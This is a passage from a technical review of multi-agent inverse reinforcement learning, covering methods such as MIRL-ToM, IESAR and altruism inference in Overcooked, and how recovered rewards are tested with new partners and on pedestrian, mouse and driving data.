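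Bui and colleagues ran a version of the same task with 128 expert episodes. The experts averaged −19.7, behaviour cloning −28.6, MIFQ −31.3, independent IQ-Learn −47.3 and MA-GAIL −136.5. MIFQ, which mixes the agents' values, closed more than half of the gap between independent learning and the experts. Behaviour cloning still came closest to the experts, possibly because the speaker only has to memorise one message per colour.

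### Beliefs about teammates

People who have just met don't know one another's goals, but most inverse methods assume that teammates predict each other correctly. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop this assumption. Their method, MIRL-ToM, starts from a list of profiles, which are reward functions that an agent might attribute to a teammate. After each action a, it updates the probability b(m) of profile m by Bayes' rule:

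$$b'(m)\ \propto\ \Pr(a\mid m)\,b(m)$$

Suppose an agent considers its teammate equally likely to have one of two profiles, one helpful and one focused on its own tasks. A teammate with the helpful profile would answer 80% of calls for help, and one with the other profile would answer 20%. If the teammate answers a call, the agent's belief in the helpful profile rises from 50% to 80%. A second answered call raises it to 94%.

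MIRL-ToM then infers each agent's reward with the single-agent maximum entropy method, simulating the teammate according to these changing beliefs. It adjusts the reward weights until each feature, such as a search or an evacuation, occurs as often in the simulation as in the demonstrations.

Wu and colleagues tested it in a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid. A Medic can search for victims, treat them and call for help, while an Explorer can search but not treat. Both must be in the same place and act together to evacuate a victim. The demonstrations were 16 trajectories of 25 steps each, from agents that knew each other's true rewards.

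The inverse method used different profiles in four conditions. Two conditions used a fixed belief about the teammate's reward, which was either the true reward or its exact opposite. The other two updated beliefs over several profiles. The table gives the Explorer's recovered weights. The last column is the sum of the differences in average feature counts between the resulting behaviour and the demonstrations. Even the true reward scores 2.25, because the simulations are random.

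| Profiles for the teammate | Responding to calls | Searching | Evacuating | Feature-count difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the Explorer's true weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| True reward only | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| True, opposite or random | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| Random, task-only or social-only | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| Opposite reward only | No convergence | No convergence | No convergence | Not reported |

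Believing that a teammate had the opposite reward made inference impossible, because such a teammate never helps to evacuate victims and one agent can't evacuate a victim alone. No weight on evacuation could therefore reproduce the demonstrations' average of 2.94 evacuations. But when the list of possible profiles included both the true profile and the opposite one, the opposite one ended with a very low probability and the weights converged.

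The true profile didn't have to be on the list either. The Explorer's behaviour matched the demonstrations even more closely when the list had only random, task-only and social-only profiles, though Wu and colleagues didn't test whether that difference was statistically significant. The method only needed some combination of profiles that predicted the teammate's behaviour well enough.

But the method could match the demonstrated behaviour without recovering the reward. With the true, opposite and random profiles, the Explorer's feature counts were as close to the demonstrations as those of the true reward. Yet evacuation, the Explorer's most important goal, had the lowest recovered weight. Responding to calls had the highest, and since an Explorer who comes when called is often in position to evacuate, the demonstrations may not separate the two motives. For the Medic, the true weights were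 0.63 for evacuating and 0.03 for waiting, but every condition that converged gave both a weight of about 0.25. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the relative importance of some features, which is true of the Medic's low weight on calling for help but not of the Explorer's and Medic's weights on evacuation.

They also generated demonstrations from agents who began without knowing each other's goals and updated their beliefs as they played. The feature-count differences were 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer, close to the 2.38 and 2.25 obtained with the true rewards in the first experiment. The method therefore reproduced the behaviour of agents with imperfect knowledge of each other, but the paper reports no recovered weights for these demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the method also recovered their reward functions.

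## Testing the reward with new partners

An agent that has adapted to its partners behaves in ways that partly reflect their habits, and inverse reinforcement learning can wrongly attribute that behaviour to the agent's preferences. For example, a cook might wait at a counter because a familiar partner brings an onion there 80% of the time if the cook waits, and never if the cook walks away. Suppose we add 7.6 to the cook's reward for waiting and subtract 10 from its reward for the first action after an onion arrives. At γ = 0.95, the expected later loss is 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6, so the two changes cancel and the cook behaves as before. With a partner who never brings onions, the cook would gain 7.6 for every step of waiting and never incur the later loss.

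The added terms are potential shaping averaged over one partner's habits. Shaping that depends on the actual next state cancels out with any partner. But a reward that takes only the state and the agent's own action as input gives waiting in a given state the same value whether or not the partner brings an onion, so it has to use the average.

Unlike retraining with the same partners, pairing the cook with a new one can reveal this error, because it changes the dynamics the cook faces even if the kitchen stays the same.

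### IESAR and its two guarantees

Fu and colleagues call their reduction to single-agent problems IESAR, for inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction. With the other agents' estimated policies held fixed, it solves one inverse problem per agent:

$$\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le c}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[R_\theta(\pi)-R_\theta(\pi_E)\big]$$

Here R_θ(π) is the return of policy π under a reward with parameters θ, and π_E is the expert's policy. The method searches for a reward under which the best policy's return is at most slightly higher than the expert's, a condition the zero reward also meets.

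Both guarantees assume that the single-agent method is "utility matching" up to some ε, meaning that any policy optimal for the learned reward must earn within ε of the expert's return, whichever allowed reward is the true one. If so, the observed joint policy is an ε-equilibrium under the learned rewards in any Markov game. This holds even if the game has several equilibria, and it doesn't require computing one. But the guarantee covers only the experts' original behaviour, and agents who retrain together could still reach a different joint policy.

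The stronger guarantee covers retrained agents, but only in one-shot games. If the experts were within δ of an equilibrium, the retrained agents are within 2Nε + δ of an equilibrium under the true rewards. The proof replaces the experts with retrained agents one by one. In a one-shot game, each replacement changes only the rewards the other agents face, and the assumption covers all such changes. In a Markov game, each replacement also changes the transitions, so the argument fails.

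Utility matching is also hard when experts randomise. In Chicken's mixed equilibrium, a learner that always goes straight would count as optimal, although it gets a much lower payoff than the expert if crashes carry a large penalty. The learner needs a bonus for randomness, or some other rule, to reproduce the mixture.

### Good behaviour from a misleading reward

Fu and colleagues tested keep-away without new opponents and scored learned policies by the larger of the two players' regrets. This was 0.067 for IESAR, 0.033 for MA-GAIL and 0.032 for behaviour cloning, which they treat as roughly equal. But the agent heading for the target had an average return of −6.50 with IESAR, compared with −3.84 for the expert and about −3.9 for the other two methods. IESAR may have found a different equilibrium, or the regret may be understated because the search for a better policy stopped at a local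 optimum.

Chicken shows more clearly what can go wrong. The demonstrations contained one equilibrium, in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. IESAR returned these rewards, which depend only on each driver's own action:

| Driver | Reward for swerving | Reward for going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2 | −0.233 | 0.267 |

Drivers trained on these rewards reproduce the demonstrations exactly, with zero regret. But driver 1 always prefers to swerve and driver 2 always prefers to go straight. If two copies of driver 2 meet, they crash and each gets −10 under the true reward.

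### Player-agnostic rationality

To measure this kind of failure, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality. A recovered reward R̂_i meets the definition up to ε if, for every set of partner policies π₋ᵢ,

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\epsilon,$$

where R_i is the true reward and both expressions stand for returns. The definition rightly covers every possible partner, but it compares the best achievable returns and not the behaviour that achieves them, so even a harmless doubling of the true reward can fail the test.

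A completely wrong reward can also pass. Suppose the true reward gives an agent 1 for choosing the same action as its partner, while the recovered reward gives 1 for choosing the other action. If the partner picks A with probability p, the best return is the larger of p and 1 − p under both rewards. The difference between the two best returns is therefore zero for every partner, but an agent trained on the recovered reward chooses the wrong action unless p is one half.

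A safer measure is the agent's regret under the true reward, computed for each set of partners:

$$L_i(\pi_{-i})=\max_{\pi_i}V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-V_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

Here π̂_i is the policy that is optimal under the recovered reward against these partners, and V_i is the true return. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, driver 1's loss from using the recovered reward is 1 − 10q when q is below 0.1 and zero otherwise. Driver 2's loss is 10q − 1 when q is above 0.1, and it reaches 9 against a driver who never swerves.

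An average over partners can hide these failures. If q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, driver 1's average loss is only 0.05, but its loss against a driver who always yields is 1.

### New opponents in an auction

Fu and colleagues' own test with new opponents uses auctions, where a winning bidder's reward is known to be the item's value to that bidder minus the price. The only unknown is the bidder's average valuation. In simulated auctions with four bidders, IESAR's estimates approached the true averages under three sets of rules, including two under which bidders gain by bidding less than their valuation.

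They then took rewards learned in a first-price auction and lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1. The table gives the first bidder's average payoff:

| How the first bidder chooses its bids | Original opponents | Opponents with lower valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium under the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Cloned bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Learned reward: neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
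| Learned reward: valuation only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Agents using the neural network's reward earned 87% of the equilibrium payoff against the original opponents but 79% against the new ones. Against the new opponents, they did no better than a cloned strategy, which can't adapt. Agents using the valuation reward earned 98% against the original opponents and 99% against the new ones.

The valuation reward transferred well because the experimenters supplied the auction's rules, leaving only one number to learn. In most applications, more is unknown. *DIML* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of learning the shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs.

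Fu and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to record the same agent with several different partners, but they don't test it.

### Why a second partner helps

In an example from Freihaut and Ramponi, two hunters each get 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise. Both choose noisily, one more so than the other. At equilibrium, the more erratic hunter hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%.

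Write x for the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and y for the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. The hunters' choices reveal two averages:

$$0.89\,x-0.11\,y=2.56,\qquad 0.78\,x-0.22\,y=2.12$$

Each equation alone has infinitely many solutions. If both hunters have the same payoffs, the two equations together give x = 3 and y = 1. Observing one hunter with two partners would give the same two equations without assuming that the hunters share payoffs.

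The partners need to differ substantially. If the first average is 0.05 too high and the second 0.05 too low, the estimate of y rises from 1 to 1.76. With partners who hunt stag 90% and 10% of the time, the same errors would shift x and y by only 0.06 each.

### Separating preferences from altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop this idea for Markov games. They give each agent an intrinsic reward r_i for its own actions and an altruism level α_i. In a group g of n agents, agent i acts on the reward

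$$R_{g,i}(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\,k\neq i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

A selfish agent has α_i = 0. At α_i = 1, an agent values the others' average intrinsic reward as much as its own, and at α_i = −1 it values lowering that average as much as raising its own reward. The game is zero-sum if every agent's level is −1, and fully cooperative if every level is n − 1.

A cook who stands in front of the pot might like the spot or might want to stop a partner from cooking. Pairing the cook with a new partner who only delivers soup helps show which explanation is right, because blocking the pot no longer directly harms anyone.

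Altruism affects an agent's behaviour only through the agent's influence on later states. In a one-shot game, the altruism term depends only on the other agents' actions, so it cancels when the agent compares its own actions.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that recordings of one group in a logit equilibrium identify the intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping, even if the analyst knows every altruism level. The shaping averages over the current partners' behaviour, as in the example of the waiting cook.

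A second group can remove this ambiguity. Write P_a^g for the transition probabilities that agent i faces in group g when it takes action a, arranged as a matrix with one row and column per state. A change to agent i's reward goes unnoticed in both groups only if there are potentials φ and φ′ with

$$(I-\gamma P_a^{g})\,\phi=(I-\gamma P_a^{g'})\,\phi'\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

The rank condition requires that only constant potentials solve these equations. Equivalently, the matrix that combines them, with 2|𝒮| columns for |𝒮| states, must have rank 2|𝒮| − 1. The condition fails if the partners in both groups behave identically. It also fails if agent i's actions don't affect what happens next, in which case altruism has no visible effect either.

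For a selfish agent, two such groups determine the intrinsic reward up to a constant. Two such groups alone are not enough for an agent that cares about others, because the others' unknown rewards also appear in its equations. If every agent appears in two groups that meet the condition, the analyst can recover all intrinsic rewards up to constants and all altruism levels exactly. The result also assumes, without stating it, that the partners' intrinsic rewards vary between states, because caring about a partner whose reward is constant does not affect an agent's behavior.

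One extra agent is enough to form the groups. With n + 1 agents, the analyst can record the groups {1, …, n}, {2, …, n + 1} and {1, 3, …, n + 1}, so that each agent appears at least twice. When n = 2, these are the three possible pairs. The rank condition must still hold for each agent, and Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice.

### Two Bayesian methods

Because the rank condition is hard to check, Villin and Dimitrakakis combine the evidence from all the groups to estimate a probability distribution over rewards. Their direct reward posterior (DRP) method proposes intrinsic rewards and altruism levels, computes each group's logit equilibrium, and calculates how likely the recorded actions are under that equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium for every proposal is slow.

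The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) starts by sampling policies that could have produced each group's recordings. It then gives a reward more weight if those policies are close to equilibrium under it. One version measures closeness by the most that any agent could gain by deviating. The other, the policy stability gap (PSG), compares each agent's policy with the logit response to its current action values:

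$$\Delta=\max_i\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\Vert\,\sigma_i(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here σ_i is the logit response and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a cook waits 80% of the time in some state and a candidate reward implies 50%, that state contributes 0.19.

Computing the PSG requires only the action values of the current policies, not a search for a best response or an equilibrium. The PSG relaxes the rationality assumption but doesn't remove it, because it still uses the logit response as its standard of good play, even though Villin and Dimitrakakis describe PORP as free of behavioural assumptions.

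### Random games

The main test used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from a pool of four agents, which allowed four groups, and each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps in total. Altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. Errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. The paper's heading for intrinsic rewards includes an additional factor of 1,000, so those values are best compared only with each other.

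| Method | Groups | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with the PSG | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| DRP | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| PORP with gains from deviating | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| PORP with the PSG | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| DRP | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| PORP with gains from deviating | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 |

If a random guess is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5, an altruism error of 0.024 means that estimates were typically off by about 0.6, and MAMQL's estimates were typically off by about 3.8. MA-AIRL's estimates were worse than random guesses.

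Villin and Dimitrakakis gave MAMQL and MA-AIRL the altruism model and the true level of noise but didn't extend them to several groups, so the fairest comparison is with the other methods' one-group results. With one group instead of several, PORP's altruism error rose almost fifteenfold, while DRP's rose only from 0.040 to 0.059. DRP's small increase is surprising because, in theory, one group can't determine the rewards. Its assumptions about likely rewards probably supplied some of the missing information.

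In additional tests by Villin and Dimitrakakis, intrinsic-reward estimates were no better than random guessing when the prior over rewards was nearly uniform. Inference was also difficult when the agents behaved very randomly or almost deterministically. DRP took 103 minutes on the main test, compared with about six minutes for PORP with the PSG.

A second set of games had four players and only 16 states. Inference was extremely difficult with one group but substantially easier with five. With a fixed number of demonstrations, adding still more groups left less data for each.

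### The Overcooked test

The kitchen test checks whether recovered rewards can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Three chefs work in pairs in a kitchen with 3,420 states and five actions. Chef 1 gets a reward of 1 for delivering soup, chef 3 gets a reward of 1 for cooking it, and chef 2 gets rewards for both. All three are selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0.

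Each method received 1,000 trajectories, either from one pair or spread across all three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with an AI partner that combined the two chefs' recovered intrinsic rewards at a chosen altruism level, from −8 to 8. The remaining chef maximised its own true intrinsic reward.

They compared each AI partner with an oracle that knew the true rewards. Policy error measures how far its action probabilities were from the oracle's, and chef value error measures the resulting difference in the human role's return. Lower is better throughout:

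| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error | Policy error | Chef value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with the PSG, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP with the PSG, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

MA-AIRL appears only in the random games. Behaviour cloning had the second-lowest policy error but the worst effect on the chef, so similarity to the right actions is a poor guide to whether a partner benefits.

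With recordings of all three pairs, PORP followed the oracle closely across the whole range of altruism. But it may not have distinguished the chefs' own levels. If random guesses again cover −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 means being off by about 0.26, as wide as the full range of the chefs' true levels.

The test is also easier than one with an unfamiliar partner, because the AI partner worked in the pair of chefs 1 and 2, which was in every method's training data. Only the way the two behaved towards each other was new.

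### How an agent built to help can do harm

As Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the intended altruism of MAMQL's AI partner, the chef's return didn't improve and sometimes fell.

Suppose a chef often blocked the pot out of spite, and the inverse method recovered a reward for standing there. The AI partner can hand the chef an onion or leave the chef at the pot. Under the true reward, the onion lets the chef make a soup worth 1, and leaving the chef at the pot is worth 0. The AI's own recovered reward for handing over the onion is 0.5. The chef's recovered reward is 1 for staying at the pot and 0 for cooking. At altruism level α, handing over the onion is therefore worth 0.5 to the AI and leaving the chef alone is worth α, so the AI stops helping once α exceeds 0.5.

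The error does little damage when α is near zero, because the AI partner gives the chef's recovered reward little weight. At α = 8, the partner weighs that reward, including its errors, eight times as heavily as its own. An evaluator should therefore test the recovered rewards at every altruism level a partner might have.

### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. If a chef fails to help only because it hasn't yet learned what its partner wants, the method will infer indifference. Fitting early and late episodes separately is one check, since a rising altruism estimate may reflect the chef learning what its partner wants. Wu and colleagues model this learning directly, but their method needs a list of possible goals in advance.

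The method also assumes that a chef is equally altruistic towards every partner. If a chef likes one colleague and dislikes another, no single level of altruism fits both, and the method may infer false intrinsic preferences to account for the difference. This is a problem because the method relies on comparing groups. With three chefs in three pairs, each chef has only two partners, so none is left over to test the assumption. A fourth chef would make a test possible.

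The restriction to an agent's own actions is less serious because, as Villin and Dimitrakakis point out, the state can record interactions. In Chicken, for example, a crash can be a state that both drivers enter, where they receive the penalty. But this makes the state space larger.

### What carries over to large games

The implementation uses separate parameters for every state and action, and it requires the transition probabilities as input. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest kitchen that fitted in their GPU's memory. With continuous actions, the sums in the logit formula become integrals, and with continuous states, the rank condition's matrix is impossible to write out.

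In principle, comparing groups doesn't require tables. A neural network could represent one reward per agent and train on all the groups together, with the PSG averaged over recorded states. No published test shows how well this works, and the average would give little information about states that arise only with new partners.

Single-agent results are mildly encouraging. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) studies simulated robot tasks in which the robot should also follow general norms, such as limiting the size of its actions. When the reward was learned from demonstrations of one task, the policy learned alongside it followed the norm, but a new agent trained on that reward did not. A reward learned across several tasks had a correlation of 0.81 with the true reward. However, changing the task is easier to control than changing a partner, because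 a task doesn't adapt.

Large groups drawn from a small pool overlap heavily. With 17 agents in groups of 16, three groups may satisfy the rank condition, but an agent in two of them has 14 of the same 15 partners in both. Unless replacing the other partner changes how the rest behave, the groups give almost the same equations, and small estimation errors become large errors in the reward, as with the hunters who chose stag 78% and 89% of the time. Reducing the overlap requires a larger pool of agents.

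### A procedure for testing with new partners

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a single-agent method for choosing which demonstrations to record. The method first cycles through all the available dynamics. Once the reward estimate is reliable, it collects demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes finitely many states, a reward that is linear in known features, and an expert with a known noise level.

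In a game, the analyst chooses groups instead of dynamics, and can't know how a group will behave before recording it. The initial cycle is therefore essential. A test for an experimenter who knows the true rewards could run as follows:

1. **Record overlapping groups.** With four agents who work in pairs, record all six pairs. Fit the rewards to (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4), which gives each agent two partners, and hold out (1, 2) and (3, 4).
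2. **Add demonstrations where the estimate is weak.** After the first cycle, return to the fitting groups that best separate the rewards still in contention. Liao and colleagues construct a set of feasible rewards when their own rank condition fails, and the same approach works here. If every reward in the set favours the same behaviour with a held-out partner, the remaining ambiguity is harmless for that partner.
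3. **Include partners who call for different behaviour.** In Chicken, the test needs drivers who go straight less than 10% of the time and others who do so more often. Scripted partners can fill gaps that the recorded agents leave.
4. **Hold the new partner fixed and train a new agent.** Train it on the recovered reward, score it on the true one and compute the loss L_i. Train a control agent on the true reward with the same algorithm. For rewards with an altruism term, the partner's intrinsic reward must come from its other groups.
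5. **Let the partner adapt.** Repeat the test while both agents learn, as in the auction, and compare the outcomes with those of control pairs.

The recovered reward fails the test if the new agent's loss with any held-out partner is clearly larger than the control's, even if its average loss is small. It also does not justify using inverse reinforcement learning if the new agent does no better than a cloned policy, as happened with the neural reward in the auction. A reward meant to guide a helpful agent also fails if a partner's true return falls as the intended altruism rises, when the oracle's help would have raised that return.

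## Judging recovery when the true reward is unknown

All the scores described so far depend on the true reward, so nobody can compute them for a pedestrian or a mouse. An experimenter can decide when a mouse gets food, but the mouse may also value being near its partner.

The evidence is therefore indirect. This table ranks the main kinds by how much they can reveal about the reward, from most to least:

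| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions after the setting or partners change | The reward, for changes of that kind | A small change tests little, and people and animals may learn as they adapt |
| Independent measurements, such as brain recordings | A link between the inferred quantities and something besides the recorded behaviour | The measurements may reflect position or movement instead |
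| Agreement across individuals | A pattern that isn't just noise | A biased method can make the same error for everyone |
| Likelihood of held-out actions | The policy, including how much it varies | Many rewards lead to the same policy |
| Trajectory error | The typical path | A wrong policy can have a lower error than the right one |

### Predicting more of the same behaviour

To compute a held-out likelihood, the analyst fits a reward to some recordings and averages the log-probability of the M actions in the others:

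$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\hat\pi_i\big(a_i^{(m)}\mid s^{(m)}\big)$$

Here π̂_i is the policy that the recovered reward implies for agent i. Higher scores are better, and random guessing among five actions scores −1.61. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) used held-out actions to test rewards inferred for individual mice. The inferred rewards can switch during a trial or change as the animal learns, and a held-out test can show whether this flexibility improves prediction.

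A high likelihood on held-out games is stronger evidence for the policy than for the reward. For example, the two prisoner's dilemma rewards that differ by 3 whenever the partner cooperates predict the same one-shot play. At λ = 1, both have an expected score of −0.58, so holding out more games would not help distinguish them.

Repetitive behaviour can also make the test too easy. *A normative theory of social conflict* (Shuvaev, Amelchenko and colleagues, 2023) modelled fights between mice as a game much like Chicken, in which each mouse attacks or defends. After about three days, most winners always attacked and most losers always defended, so a model that repeated each mouse's last action would predict their behaviour well. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore computed the likelihood only from days 1–3 and days 21–22, when the mice met opponents of equal status.

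Trajectory error, the distance between predicted and recorded paths, can be lower for a wrong policy than for the correct one. Suppose two people meet head-on, and one steps half a metre to the left or right with equal probability. A model that predicts a collision is always half a metre off, so its root mean square error is 0.5 m. The correct model picks a side at random, so it is either exactly right or a metre off, and its root mean square error is 0.71 m. The correct model would still have the higher likelihood.

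### Pedestrians at a busy crossing

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) uses trajectory error as its main evidence. Its maximum entropy method gives each pedestrian separate weights for distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort. A game solver generates paths from the current weights, and the method adjusts one pedestrian's weights at a time until the average features match those in the recordings.

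The method assumes that people keep a constant velocity. When they walk almost straight, the cost function has hardly any curvature, and the formula for the randomness of their actions stops working. Chandra and colleagues fix this by adding randomness. They set the amount with a heuristic formula and do not determine how much the added randomness changes the agents' behaviour.

They tested the method on the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, the JRDB and SCAND datasets for robot navigation among people, and Speedway, their own recordings from a university campus. The baselines included single-agent maximum entropy learning and forecasting networks such as PECNet, HST, Trajectron++ and Expert-Goals, which predict paths without inferring a reward.

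The errors below are in metres, except for JRDB, which has its own error score. By the usual convention for these datasets, the first number in each pair is the average error along the path and the second is the error at its end. The ETH/UCY figures are averages over five scenes, recalculated because some published averages also include Speedway.

| Method | ETH/UCY | Speedway | SCAND | JRDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
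| Single-agent maximum entropy | 0.52, 1.17 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.42, 0.85 | 4.249 |
| PECNet | 0.29, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.55, 1.20 | 3.939 |
| HST | 0.21, 0.37 | 0.35, 0.68 | – | 2.506 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.29, 0.75 | – | – |
| Expert-Goals | 0.19, 0.36 | 0.29, 0.69 | – | – |
| Chandra and colleagues' method | 0.22, 0.36 | 0.26, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.67 | 2.640 |

Chandra and colleagues' method predicts well, especially on Speedway and SCAND. They acknowledge that they don't know the pedestrians' true costs, yet they conclude from the low error on Speedway that their method "most accurately recovers the ground truth reward functions". But a low error doesn't show that a method has recovered a reward function, because Expert-Goals predicts about as well on ETH/UCY without one.

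A reward can also omit the social part of walking and still predict well. Suppose someone walks for ten seconds and spends two of them half a metre to one side to let another person pass. A reward only for reaching the goal predicts a straight line, with an average error of 0.1 m and no error at the final position. Both are lower than any error in the table, but a robot using this reward would never make way for people.

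For the Speedway data, Chandra and colleagues recorded 20 individual tracks, five in each of four directions, and combined them in threes to make 500 joint trajectories. Unless all 20 people crossed at about the same time, many of these trios never met. Their tracks could pass through each other, which would make people seem less concerned about collisions than they are. Each track appears in 75 of the 500 combinations, so if the combinations rather than the individual tracks were split into 60% training and 40% test data, almost every test track was also in the training data.

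The comparison with the single-agent method is more informative about rewards because both methods infer them. But the multi-agent method both gives each person separate weights and models how people respond to each other. Testing a version with separate weights but no interaction would show which change reduced the error.

### Five pairs of mice

In October 2026, *MA-UITD* applied its offline method to recordings of mice and examined the inferred rewards themselves. Two mice had to go to the same zone to get a reward. With training, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own location. Closeness to the partner mattered more in the follower's inferred reward than in the leader's (P = 0.026 across five pairs, in a paired t-test at one short distance).

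The data support the direction of the difference better than its size. With five pairs, this P value corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.8 times the estimated difference. The t-test also assumes roughly normal differences, which is hard to check with five values. A signed-rank test doesn't need that assumption, but with five pairs its two-sided P value can't be below 0.0625.

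The form of the reward also shaped the finding. An animal's reward could depend on almost anything, so *MA-UITD* allowed only three parts:

$$\hat r_i = f_i(\text{own position}) + g_i(\text{partner's position}) + h_i(\text{distance between them})$$

This sum can't express the task's rule. Suppose a mouse values being in a reward zone with its partner, but not being there alone or being close to its partner elsewhere. The location and closeness terms would then both be zero, and so would their sum when both mice are in the zone. The method therefore has to attribute the shared payoff to location, closeness or both.

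Two mice with the same goal could get different recovered rewards. A leader that heads for the zones appears to value places, while a follower that heads for the leader appears to value closeness. But the follower might stay close only because it doesn't know which zone the leader will choose. The difference in recovered rewards is good evidence that the mice had different roles, but weaker evidence that followers value closeness more.

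The agreement across pairs doesn't settle this, because the same restriction applied to all of them. The data also provide little evidence about the very shortest distances, where *MA-UITD* marks the curves as sparsely sampled. In states the mice rarely or never visited, the inferred rewards depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

### Evidence from outside the recorded behaviour

The mouse recordings come from Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*. They also recorded neural activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and could decode inferred value functions from it. Disrupting this activity impaired cooperation, particularly when the disruption was in followers, and changed how the mice weighed cues about themselves and their partners. They inferred the value functions with their own inverse method, so the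 decoding does not directly test MA-UITD's rewards.

Decoding the inferred reward from neural activity also doesn't show that the reward is correct. Suppose the region encodes the distance between two mice, and the inferred reward falls as that distance grows. A decoder could recover this reward from the activity, but it could recover one that rises with distance equally well. A useful control tests whether the activity predicts the inferred reward better than it predicts other functions of the same positions. The disruption experiment is stronger evidence that the region matters for cooperation, though it doesn't show which reward the animals pursue.

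Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, first tested their method on a simulated foraging task, where it recovered the known value function and the agents' beliefs about each other. In a non-cooperative task with monkeys, the monkeys' inferred predictions about each other correlated with the social hierarchy, which supports the inferred beliefs more directly than the inferred rewards. When people cooperated in a hallway task, the inferred maps of their goals changed as they became more proficient.

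When the agents are people, an analyst can also ask them about their motives. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real traffic to infer how drivers signal their intentions and probe those of others during lane changes. For mandatory lane changes, their model's prediction error was up to 20% lower than that of a version without communication. In a separate experiment with people driving, questionnaire scores correlated positively with the inferred communication variables. Drivers' answers provide information that trajectories don't, though drivers may misjudge their own motives.

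### Changing the road, the partner or the task

Many driving studies infer rewards in order to predict or plan:

- Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, infer how many steps ahead drivers reason about each other, along with their rewards.
- *SocialTraj* (2025) infers a single angle for each vehicle, which describes how the driver weighs personal benefit against benefit to others.
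- *HAD-Gen* (2025) sorts drivers into styles, infers one reward per style and then trains simulated vehicles together on those rewards.
- Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, use a network that reads past movements and the map to infer each agent's cost weights, for tasks such as merging onto a motorway.

Estimating only a few parameters makes inference easier, but errors in the rest of the model can distort the estimates. If a driver leaves a large gap because the road is wet, and the model ignores the weather, a method like *SocialTraj* could wrongly attribute the gap to consideration for other drivers. Testing predictions of the same driver's behaviour on a dry road would help distinguish the two explanations.

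Theory gives some reason to expect rewards to transfer when the dynamics change only slightly. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, study games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and random disturbances. For the version without constraints, they prove that the difference in cost between policies based on the inferred and the true parameters grows at most linearly with the change in dynamics and the error in the parameters. Performance also declined linearly in their traffic simulation and robot experiments. With real people, however, the analyst doesn't know the error in the parameters, so can't calculate the bound.

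*Culturally-attuned AI* (2025) infers rewards from how people from two cultural groups play Overcooked, then tests whether agents trained on those rewards make altruistic choices in new scenarios. The most informative comparison is between the agents' choices and those of people from the same groups in the same scenarios. A cloned policy should be evaluated the same way.

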